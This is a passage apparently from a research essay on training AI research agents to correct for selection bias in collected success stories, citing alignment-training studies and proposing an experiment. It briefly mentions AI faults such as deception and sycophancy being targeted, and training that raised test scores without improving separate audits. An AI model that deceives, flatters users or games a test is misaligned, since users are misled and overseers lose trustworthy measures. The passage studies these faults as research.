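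The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Their better methods are exceptions that they found by trying many datasets, mostly on older and smaller models. Lindsey's remark is a general judgement that allows for such exceptions, but it is a good reason not to assume that a new dataset will work as well.

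*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers more encouraging evidence. In the study, AI agents developed training methods for ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in long conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, all ten faults already had public benchmarks for the agents to optimize. No comparable benchmark exists for trusting selected success stories, so a developer would have to build one before using this approach.

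It may also help to explain principles to a model before training it on examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on synthetic documents about the rules they should follow. Two models given the same fine-tuning afterward could adopt different values, depending on which rules the documents had discussed. Documents explaining why failures go missing might also affect what an agent learns from a few corrected forum reports.

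### The experiment that is still missing

None of these studies trained a research agent to correct for missing failures. Four methods are untested for this purpose: scoring estimated success rates with the Brier score, applying fixed criteria about who is missing, giving advice that explains selection effects, and training on simulated forums or registries.

A developer could compare the main options by adapting the design of *Teaching Claude Why*. One copy of a model would train on correct estimates alone, a second on the same estimates with reasons, and a third on conversations in which people bring stories they have collected and ask what the stories show. A fourth would receive the Brier reward on simulated worlds. All four would train on cases about side businesses and diets, with a mixture of biased and complete evidence.

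The test would then use other subjects, such as accounting software and violin lessons. It should include complete registers, which the agent should believe, and complaints boards, for which it should adjust its estimates upwards. A copy that lowers its estimates for forums, registers and complaints boards alike has learned to doubt everything, even if it did well on the side businesses. The developer should also give each copy ordinary research tasks to check whether its accuracy has fallen. Damani and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis before calibration training on math problems. Its calibration on other subjects improved, but its accuracy on them fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.
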